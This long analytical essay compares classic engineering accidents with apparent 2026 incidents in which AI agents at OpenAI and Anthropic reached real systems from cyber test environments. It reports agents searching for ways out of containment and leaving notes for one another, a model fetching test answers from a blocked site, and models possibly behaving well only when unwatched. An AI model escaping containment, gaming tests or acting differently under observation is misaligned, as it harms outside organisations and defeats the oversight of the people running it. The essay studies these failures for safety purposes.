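A shared contractor can also fix every client's tests at once and warn all its clients when one finds a problem. This works only if the contractor is open about what went wrong. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected. It later published its findings, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that they added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

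Anthropic's tests had another common cause of failure. Claude had been told there was no internet access, and the mistake that opened the connection also made that instruction false. Claude's own judgement might have been a second safeguard, since a model that recognises a real company can stop, but a model that relied on the instruction would mistake real systems for part of the test. Anthropic thinks that clearer limits on where to search would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

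The common cause does not explain every breach that summer. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas at Irregular the connection was already open. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model sent phishing emails to real software developers. ComplexDiscovery adds a case in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI fetched test answers from a website that its test environment should have blocked. Replacing Irregular would have prevented only some of these incidents. In several of them, the companies had removed safeguards from the models to measure what they could do, and then relied on the test environment to contain them.

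### How long the victims waited

The time between a breach and a warning to the victim consists of the time the company takes to discover what its agents did and the time it then takes to tell someone.

| Breach | Access | Company found out | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not reach |
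| Australian Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September |

The third case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the access, and 10 to 40 days after finding out about it at some point in August. Anthropic's earliest victim waited at least as long to be told, but Anthropic did not know about the breach for nearly all of that time. A parliamentary hearing followed the Medicare case on 6 October.

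Those affected by a breach can change passwords and preserve records without a full explanation, and they may hold evidence the company lacks. These are reasons to contact a government early, even though a company may want to be sure of its facts first. OpenAI benefited from such evidence in July, when it asked Hugging Face about the login details and had the connection confirmed the same day.

OpenAI has been less forthcoming about whether there were other cases. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked whether OpenAI knew of any, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission later confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the legal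 deadline. LawAI considers it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach triggered US state reporting laws.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check its contractors more rigorously. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package service from the test environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it.

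Some of these measures were temporary. OpenAI at first cut off all outgoing network connections from the test environment, but its longer-term plan allows some research to use the internet through a controlled service. It also planned to reinstate models case by case, with new restrictions and monitoring.

OpenAI reports that the instructions and software used in its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. It also says that its new monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI based both claims on its own tests after the event, and METR did not examine them.

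Better monitoring would not have been enough, because staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, so pausing is now the default. OpenAI is also developing a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody responds to an alert. The 30-minute rule will be hard to keep if most alerts are false, since every pause delays research and staff will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

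## What the cases share and where they differ

*Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of why engineering projects fail, draws on decades of accident reports and finds that accidents in different industries have similar causes. The table compares the four cases on seven points.

| | Therac-25 | Bhopal | Uber test car | 2026 AI breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A quick correction at the console (Tyler); "set" pressed at the wrong moment (Yakima, 1987); unknown in three accidents | Water entering tank 610 by a disputed route | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Impossible tasks (OpenAI); real companies with the names of fictional targets (Irregular) |
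| Independent safeguard removed or missing | Hardware interlocks | Refrigeration, temperature alarm, flare | Volvo's automatic braking; second person in the car | Safety filters; reliable isolation from the internet |
| Earlier warnings | Injuries at three clinics before Tyler | Safety surveys, union complaints, press reports | 18 operators caught using phones | Agents' messages and internet access from May (OpenAI) |
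| What operators saw | Unexplained codes and a low or missing dose | A pressure reading within limits, on gauges they distrusted | No alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact | An alert on 27 June that seemed not to require a stop (OpenAI) |
| Organisation's first response | Said an overdose was impossible | Put off dealing with the leak; later alleged sabotage | Suspended testing and settled with the family | Let the run continue (OpenAI); stopped all cyber tests (Anthropic) |
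| Who was harmed | Six patients, three of whom died of overdoses | Thousands of residents killed, many more injured | One pedestrian killed | Organisations whose systems the agents entered, and people whose data they held |
| What ended it | A physicist's experiments, then new interlocks | The tank ran out of pressure | Uber resumed with two people per car, low speeds and Volvo's braking | Hugging Face cut off access; the AI companies stopped the tests |

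Almost everyone harmed was an outsider with no say in how the system ran. The sociologist Charles Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk". His example, in *Accidents, Normal*, is a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading the currencies its customers paid in than by insuring carefully. It cut back on property inspections and insured riskier buildings to collect more premiums. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, while the public suffered the extra fires and explosions.

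### Four patterns and their exceptions

Of the four cases, only the Therac-25 really fits the familiar explanation that people remove safeguards because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. AECL was confident enough in software to leave out the hardware interlocks, and it then treated years of use without a known overdose as proof of safety. At Bhopal, staff disabled safeguards because of persistent problems, including leaking pumps, corroded pipes and an alarm that rang all the time. Uber took the second person out of its cars so that it could run more of them. OpenAI switched off its filters to get a more accurate measurement.

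These organisations had practical reasons for doing without a safeguard, some of them good. But they all failed to make sure that the remaining safeguards were enough without it. Uber, for example, had cameras that could have partly replaced the second person, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

In the Therac-25, Bhopal, Uber and OpenAI cases, warnings reached people with enough power to act, but those people had a less alarming explanation or a reason to carry on. AECL had received most of the reports about the Therac-25, Union Carbide's management had the September 1984 survey, Uber knew that operators used their phones, and the OpenAI staff who traced the alert on 27 June could have had the run stopped. The common explanation that warnings never reach anyone able to act does fit the Therac-25 clinics, which did not know about one another's injured patients. Anthropic is an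 exception, because it apparently had no warning before it searched its records.

Kroll and colleagues give an example from finance in which a warning did arrive. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

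The Therac-25 is the only case with clear documentation of a denial based on a calculated risk figure. Union Carbide could point to seven safeguards at Bhopal, but its defence did not depend on a published probability. Uber had no formal safety plan, so its problem was too little analysis rather than misplaced trust in a risk figure. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a rare combination of events but gave no probability. Leveson observed that every software accident she had studied involved a misleading risk calculation, but this does not seem to be true of the two AI cases.

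Perrow writes that investigators usually blame operators first, because a company can then retrain a few people instead of redesigning the system. The Uber case fits this pattern best, since only Vasquez was convicted. At Bhopal, Union Carbide blamed a worker, but the court convicted executives. AECL mostly blamed hardware and told clinics that something other than its machine must have caused the injuries. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, which puts the responsibility on the organisations running the tests rather than on the model or any one operator.

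Perrow also points out that nobody investigates the plants where the same conditions led to no accident. All four cases here ended in harm, so we cannot tell from them how often an organisation ignores similar warnings and no harm follows.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory of *normal accidents* after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It depends on two properties of a system:

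- *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line.
- *Tight coupling* means that there is little slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

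A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because engineers understand how it fails even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In Perrow's view, small failures in such a plant will eventually interact in a way that nobody can understand in time. He calls this a *system accident*, and he calls it "normal" because it is inevitable in such a system, however rarely it happens.

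Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four separately. Extra safeguards do not necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact. A system with *n* parts has

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 20 parts make 190. Most pairs never affect each other, but designers have to know which ones do. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some dangerous systems, shrink others, and redesign the rest to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

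Bhopal happened in the year Perrow published his theory of normal accidents, and many readers took the disaster as confirmation. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal and other disasters had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow disagreed, writing that designers, managers and workers at Bhopal had all made large mistakes and that the accident was "clearly avoidable". In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he called it an accident waiting to happen because of management failures, "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it".

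Bhopal interested Perrow because it had happened only once, although hundreds of chemical plants could have caused something similar. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. In those cases the wind blew another way, few people lived nearby, or some other condition for a disaster was missing. This suggests that a chemical plant's clean record can be due largely to luck.

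The other three cases are not normal accidents either, because Perrow's definition requires everyone involved to have tried hard to be safe. The Tyler fault comes closest in its mechanics, since typing speed and magnet delays interacted in a way nobody had expected and the beam delivered its dose in a fraction of a second. But AECL had left out the interlocks that made the same fault harmless in Chicago. The Uber crash was also tightly coupled, because the software detected the emergency little more than a second before the impact. The Hugging Face breach was not tightly coupled, since OpenAI had two weeks after the June alert to stop the tests before the attack.

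*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), argues that Perrow's theory predicts accidents poorly. His chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rates as much less prone, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems complex partly because they had many accidents, which would make the argument circular. The criticism is not entirely fair, because Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous examples of "manufacturing", although Perrow lists them separately among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

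### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations to learn why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Staff there think constantly about what could fail, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people who know the work make decisions in a crisis.

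It is easy to find these habits missing in the four cases. The Bhopal supervisor put off dealing with a leak until after tea, and AECL settled on a faulty switch without proof. But anyone can find a lack of vigilance after an accident, so this is weak evidence for the theory. The research on successful organisations has the opposite problem. Suppose that 100 identical plants each have a 2 per cent chance of a major accident every year. After 30 years,

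100 × 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55

of them will have had none. A researcher who visited only those 55 might credit their good record to habits that all 100 plants shared.

Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations in these studies had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, they understood it almost completely, and safety rarely conflicted with their other goals. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain lost little by cancelling flights in bad weather. Neither Uber's self-driving division nor the AI companies had such stable technology, and the Bhopal plant was losing money.

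The practice of letting anyone stop an operation may carry over more easily. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because aborting is nearly always safe there, so the sailor doesn't need to know what the rest of the ship is doing. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another plane. OpenAI's test run in June was like the carrier, since stopping it would have sacrificed little and endangered nobody. Braking hard in traffic can cause a collision, as aborting a landing can at the airport, which is why Uber worried about false alarms.

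SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, is the favourite example of success, but it covers only flooding and recovery from it. Leveson counts no losses among SUBSAFE submarines, whereas Kroll and colleagues count the USS *Scorpion* as one, which sank after the Navy had cut safety work from an overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals in its booster rockets failed, and all seven crew members died. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff.

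According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found that NASA had followed its decision-making procedure consistently, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, reviewed it, made repairs and accepted the remaining risk. Each time the shuttle came back, that level of damage became the standard for judging the next flight. By 1986 NASA was accepting damage that its engineers would have rejected some years earlier, although nobody had decided to lower the standard.

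Both cases broadly fit Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. Small leaks were so common at Bhopal that stinging eyes did not seem urgent to workers, and Therac-25 operators were used to resuming treatment after harmless pauses. But neither case had the formal reviews that Vaughan found at NASA. Workers at Bhopal got used to leaks without any official decision that leaks were acceptable.

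Vaughan described a standard at NASA that slipped over many decisions. AECL fits that pattern poorly, because it denied that overdoses were possible rather than accepting them as normal. Uber did not simply tolerate phone use either, since it dismissed or retrained every operator it caught. The decision of 27 June at OpenAI looks more like a NASA review, because staff examined an irregularity and judged that work could continue, but it was only one decision.

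Her account also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. If she is right, replacing NASA's managers with more scrupulous ones would not have prevented the disaster. Kroll and colleagues read the case somewhat differently, emphasising that engineers warned repeatedly and that pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from prevailing. They conclude that allowing dissent is not enough unless dissenters can change the outcome.

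### Reason's layered defences

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasts a "person approach" to mistakes with a "system approach". The person approach resembles Dekker's bad apple theory, while the system approach focuses on people's working conditions and on building defences against error.

James Reason pictured defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a safeguard and the holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are *active failures*, such as an operator's slip, and others are *latent failures*, such as a poor management decision or a design flaw that may go unnoticed for years.

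The Swiss cheese model works well for Bhopal, which had many safeguards, and helps explain why nobody noticed how few were left. It is less useful for the Therac-25, which had hardly any independent safeguards.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the usual version of the model, in which holes also open and close at random. Kroll and colleagues reject this assumption, and the cases support them. At Bhopal, one unreliable pump opened several holes together, and some stayed open for months. In Tempe, Volvo's braking system shut off whenever Uber's software took over, which was when the car needed a backup. In Challenger's boosters, the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second seal behind it. According to Leveson and colleagues, the second seal also made the launch more likely, because it gave managers too much confidence. Reason's idea of latent failures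 allows for one management decision to weaken several defences, so this criticism applies more to the Swiss cheese picture than to his whole theory.

### Leveson's failures of control

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control rather than a matter of counting failures. Her model, STAMP, starts with *safety constraints*, conditions that must always hold, such as "the power is off whenever the access door is open". Engineers, managers and regulators all help enforce them. Each group gives instructions to the level below and needs feedback about what happens there.

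Anyone or anything that controls a process also needs a model of its current state. In a person, this is a set of beliefs, and in a computer it is stored data. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong. The four cases can all be described in these terms:

| Case | Constraint | Mistaken model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | No X-ray current without the target and flattener | Program treated the beam and turntable as ready for the same treatment | Independent check that they matched |
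| Bhopal | MIC stays cool and free of water | Staff thought the pressure was normal or the gauge was wrong | Working temperature alarm |
| Uber | Car keeps clear of people | Software predicted that Herzberg was standing still or in another lane; managers assumed operators were watching | Her earlier positions; regular review of recordings |
| Anthropic's tests | Agents cannot reach real systems | Staff and model both took the test to be offline | Test of the connection |

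STAMP also draws attention to where two organisations share control, since each may assume the other is handling a problem. Anthropic and Irregular had a "misunderstanding" about internet access. Uber and Volvo each had a braking system in the same car but did not arrange for the two to work together until after the crash.

STAMP fits all four cases, but it is so flexible that it could probably fit any accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that a model's assumptions shape what investigators find, and someone looking for missing feedback will always find some. A better test is whether STAMP can find hazards before an accident. Leveson and colleagues report using it on spacecraft, missile defence and outpatient surgery. In their simulation of NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, pushing staff to work faster shortened the schedule by less than 2 per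 cent, because of the extra rework, and made the design much less safe. This result comes from their own model rather than observations of a real project.

### Unavoidable or foreseeable

In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), Perrow wrote that some systems "are just too dangerous to exist", because no amount of effort can make them safe. Kroll and colleagues argue instead that the great disasters were foreseeable, and that people failed to prevent them because of six recurring problems: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, hostility to bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility down to operators.

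Chernobyl is one example of rush. The Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built quickly, and officials played down the reactors' flaws. On the night of the accident, the plant delayed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger this had created. Bloch takes a similar view of Bhopal in *Learning from Bhopal* (2017), calling it a misconception that the disaster was an extreme, isolated event.

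The two sides are closer than they seem. Perrow agreed that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger were avoidable, and he thought true system accidents were much rarer than ordinary preventable ones. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of parts that worked as designed but interacted in unforeseen ways, an explanation that closely resembles Perrow's.

The classification of an accident can change as investigators learn more. In 2011 Perrow presented Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that complex systems produce. By the end of 2012, the plant's owner had admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow wrote that the disaster had not been a normal accident.

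Much of the disagreement is about what someone would have had to foresee. AECL's engineers knew that X-ray current without a flattener was deadly, and the Therac-20 already had interlocks against it, even though hardly anyone could have predicted that a quick keyboard correction would kill a patient in Tyler. Uber did not need to predict Herzberg's exact path to know that people crossed that road on foot. In all four cases the hazard was foreseeable, even where the sequence of events leading to it was not, and a safeguard against the hazard would not have required anyone to predict that sequence. On this evidence, Kroll and colleagues have the better argument.

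Perrow also argued, more pessimistically, that production pressure and competing interests keep people in organisations from preventing even the accidents they could prevent. Showing that someone could have fixed a problem does not refute this, because the chance that nobody will fix it may still be high.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The four patterns came from other cases, so the Boeing 737 MAX can serve as a small test of them. Two crashes killed 346 people. Fortune (2020) reports that in each crash, a single sensor failed and the automatic flight-control software, MCAS, kept forcing the nose down.

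Boeing relied on pilots to correct an MCAS malfunction, though most did not know that the system existed. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing kept this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf.

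The case fits the revised pattern about safeguards, because Boeing depended on the pilots without making sure they could do the job. The warning reached Boeing, which could have acted on it, but did not reach the regulator. Boeing and the FAA also showed something like AECL's misplaced confidence. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) says that between the two crashes they agreed MCAS needed changes but judged the risk too low to justify more than the safety directive already in force.

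The pattern of blaming the operator fits the 737 MAX less well, at least in Congress, where the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed Boeing and the FAA (Shepardson, 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). Boeing's argument for MCAS also resembles AECL's reuse of Therac-20 software. As Kroll and colleagues report, Boeing told regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

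## How far the lessons carry over to AI

Boeing treated the good record of MCAS on a tanker as evidence that a different version would be safe on an airliner. AI developers can make a similar mistake with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks they use to score a model. A benchmark score measures how the model performs under test conditions, but safety also depends on how people use the model and what happens when it is wrong.

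### What a benchmark leaves out

The title of Kroll and colleagues' paper, *Unsafe at any AUC*, refers to a common measure of models that sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without a disease. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

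A hospital that uses such a model must also decide how high a risk should trigger an alert, who receives the alert and what they should do. The AUC would be the same even if doctors ignored every alert. Kroll and colleagues count all these arrangements as part of the AI system, so in their view no score can show that a system is safe.

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The earlier cases already illustrate most of them, such as the difference between reliability and safety, but he also turns her idea of control into a useful test for automated decisions. Whoever or whatever makes the decision needs the safety limits, feedback and accurate model that STAMP requires, as well as the power to change the situation.

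Dobbe applies this test to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk classification system. The authorities had plenty of power to act, but they relied on illegitimate data, did not consider what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against one. Some families had to sell their homes. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent families, but those it did accuse would still have needed a proper way to object.

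Macrae sorts the causes of the Uber crash into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, cultural and epistemic (concerning what people know). His most useful addition is the *learning lag*, which occurs when a company's operations produce surprises faster than its staff can study them. In one reported near miss, an Uber test car drove on the pavement, and in another a car nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane. Staff reportedly took several days to review these incidents. A few days before Herzberg's death, a manager who thought the fleet was too big for the review team advised, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

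If a fleet produces 50 surprising events a week and staff can review 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week. Doubling the fleet without hiring more reviewers raises that growth to 70. Macrae concludes that a company should expand its operations only as fast as it can learn from them. He calls his framework provisional because it comes from a single crash. His evidence on the learning lag comes from press reports rather than the NTSB.

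Kroll and colleagues also match each of the six organisational problems they found in past disasters with a current habit in the AI industry. For example, companies release trial versions that other businesses then depend on, and their safety reviewers often can't block a release. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, the hospital may blame the nurse whose job was to check the recommendation. The paper illustrates these habits with selected examples and does not measure how common they are.

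### The health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

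The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its developers treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the software gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

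UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Government Technology. This was true, but it was not a defence, because the software met a faulty specification. A more accurate version would have predicted the lower spending on Black patients even more closely.

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sold the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems also used other information to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). The objection is fair in principle, since safety depends on the whole system. At this hospital, though, Black patients made up 18.2 per cent of the programme, so the doctors' judgement seems to have corrected very little of the bias.

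New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, Becker's Hospital Review reports. The researchers then combined past spending with other measures, which removed 84 per cent of the bias, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union. Another supplier, Milliman, tested its own models for the same problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* later examined whether the choice of input data also affects which patients a model selects. It is less clear how many health systems changed their software.

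### Models without a full specification

Leveson and Turner could explain the Tyler overdose step by step because a programmer had written each step. Developers of a learned model choose the training data and a target instead of writing the steps, and training adjusts the model until its output fits. No document specifies what the model should do with every possible input, so testers have no complete specification to check it against.

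Training data can be a poor substitute for a specification. Macrae describes a model for advising whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk because such patients had done better than others in its data. They had done better because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The model had learned a real pattern, but a doctor who followed its ratings might have sent these patients home.

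However, incomplete specifications are an old problem. Dobbe quotes Leveson's finding that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Leveson partly blames what she calls the *curse of flexibility*. Software has few physical limits, so people keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. Dobbe considers large language models an extreme case.

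Engineers can also specify a hazard without specifying the whole model. "The agent must not reach outside systems" is a precise rule, and a network barrier can enforce it whatever the model does. "The chatbot must not give dangerous medical advice" is much less precise, because the same answer may be safe for one patient and harmful for another. Interlocks therefore carry over well to hazards that depend on what a model can reach, but less well to hazards in what it tells people.

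Even a complete specification would not rule out hidden flaws in an AI system. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), cite KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Researchers found a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, but nobody had noticed the flaw in ordinary play.

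### One fault for millions of users

Only eleven Therac-25s were built, all running much the same software and sharing its faults, whereas a popular AI model may serve millions of people. Kroll and colleagues give an example from ordinary software: a faulty update to a security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

A shared model can also weaken people's checks on one another. A second doctor can often catch the first one's mistake, but if both accept the same model's answer, they will make the same mistakes. This is a common-cause failure, like the leaking pump at Bhopal, so engineers already know to look for it, but a single fault in a shared model can reach more people before anyone finds it.

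### Models that keep changing

A safety analysis describes a system at one point in time. The organisations in the high-reliability studies used technology that changed slowly, but an AI company may update a model every few weeks while its customers find new uses for it. Macrae points out that AI companies often develop a system while operating it, as Uber did on public roads. A regulator that expects a finished product may have no rules for this.

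Frequent changes also make a good record less useful. A rare failure, like the Yakima fault, takes many trials to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails at a rate below *p*, a tester needs *n* uses in a row without a failure, where roughly

*n* = 3/*p*

For a rate of one in a million, that is 3 million uses. A hospital that uses a model 10,000 times a week would take almost six years to reach that number, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would reach it in about 43 minutes.

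The chatbot's developer therefore seems to have a great advantage over AECL, but the calculation relies on somebody noticing every failure and on future questions resembling today's.

### Harm that nobody reports

A patient with a radiation burn knows that something has happened to her, even if the manufacturer denies it. The patients whom the cost-based software passed over could not know, because none of them could compare their scores with thousands of others. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they had both the scores and the medical records.

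*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes another such case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of these, missed 44 and raised 159 false alarms. A doctor would have found one real case for every eight alerts. That rate might seem reasonable for a serious illness, but nothing on her screen would have shown the cases the model missed.

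The idea of a hazard still applies here, since a score that understates need can lead to harm. The practice of waiting for accidents and then investigating them carries over less well. Reporting failed at the Therac-25 clinics because AECL did not connect the reports it received, but a fault like this one may not produce any reports.

### Agents that work against their safeguards

The most serious difference is that AI agents can search for weaknesses in the systems that contain them, whereas a gas tank may leak at a weak weld but does not look for one. OpenAI's agents searched for ways out of their test environment and helped one another by leaving notes.

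Calculations that treat failures as random can understate the risk from an AI agent that searches for a way past a barrier. Suppose a barrier has 1,000 possible routes through it and only one is open. A fault that strikes one route at random gets through one time in 1,000, but an agent that can try every route gets through every time. A second barrier helps less than it would against random faults, because the agent can search that one too.

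Engineers have experience with this kind of problem from computer security and preventing sabotage, but not from most accident research. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a *security mindset*: looking at a system as an attacker would and planning for the worst case instead of the average one.

They also expect the problem to grow. An AI system that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", so competition may favour the second. This prediction is based on an analogy with evolution, and laws and customers could still favour the first. Companies do withdraw models that misbehave visibly, but that would not remove a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching. If an agent can tell it is in a test, a clean test record is much weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

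### What is easier with AI

Some problems that hampered the older investigations are less serious with AI. The Therac-25 kept no log of what its computer had done, while METR had tens of thousands of the agents' messages to read. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace than many physical products because developers' tools save every version automatically. They add that companies seldom keep such good records of why they made a change, which is often what an investigator most needs.

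Developers can also run a model through many simulated situations before releasing it to the public. Simulation costs far less than damaging real equipment, but a company has to take it seriously. Uber reportedly paid its simulation engineers less than their colleagues, and its simulation and driving software were not always compatible.

A company can release a new model to a few users first, say 1 per cent, so that a fault found at that stage never reaches the other 99 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues favour slow releases for this reason, since serious flaws can take years to appear. A short trial is good at revealing frequent and obvious faults, but it could easily have missed the bias in the health-care software.

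Companies can also withdraw AI systems faster. The FDA and AECL spent more than a year agreeing on repairs to the Therac-25, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off the same day. It can't switch off copies that other people have because they stole the model or the company published it. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that people may refuse to switch off AI systems that run power grids or other essential services. A quick shutdown also requires somebody to order it, and the OpenAI staff who traced the alert on 27 June did not.

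### Whether AI needs new safety concepts

Kroll and colleagues do not think these differences justify inventing AI safety from scratch. They reject questions about risk "from AI", meaning AI as a disaster in itself, and about risks from hypothetical future inventions. They think these questions distract from the harm that existing systems already do. They also think much work on *alignment*, which aims to make models behave as people intend, improves how a component functions rather than making the whole system safe.

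Kroll and colleagues argue that surprising behaviour is not special to AI. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode in a sensor circuit into a capacitor, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently. They also argue that software can be managed carefully even when it changes constantly. Large internet companies agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and they delay new features when a service exceeds the limit. The example is convincing, but downtime costs the company money, while a patient left out of a care programme may cost the software's supplier nothing. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure, including regulation, may be necessary where a company's interests differ from those of the people its software affects.

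Hendrycks's work has been cited as an example of treating AI as completely new, but that description does not fit his 2023 overview with Mazeika and Woodside well. The overview discusses Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Perrow, and it recommends the habits of high-reliability organisations, though it calls them "not a panacea". It argues that nuclear engineers have accidents despite a well-established theory of how reactors work, whereas AI developers do not understand the inner workings of their models. Organisations should therefore expect AI accidents and concentrate on keeping them from becoming catastrophes.

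One of its examples closely resembles what happened at AECL. OpenAI researchers training a model to write helpful, uplifting text accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying up the code. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run. Ordinary remedies would have worked, because the mistake was a routine coding error.

The two papers also agree that better performance is not the same as safety. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training a chatbot to please its users makes it less offensive but also more capable, and therefore more dangerous in some uses. They call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such gains as progress on safety.

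The papers disagree about what some of the old accidents show. Hendrycks and colleagues say Chernobyl happened without outside pressure, because the Soviet state faced no commercial competition. Kroll and colleagues use it as an example of rushing. Theirs is the better reading, because production quotas delayed the safety test. The disaster still supports the narrower claim that an organisation can cut corners even without a competitor.

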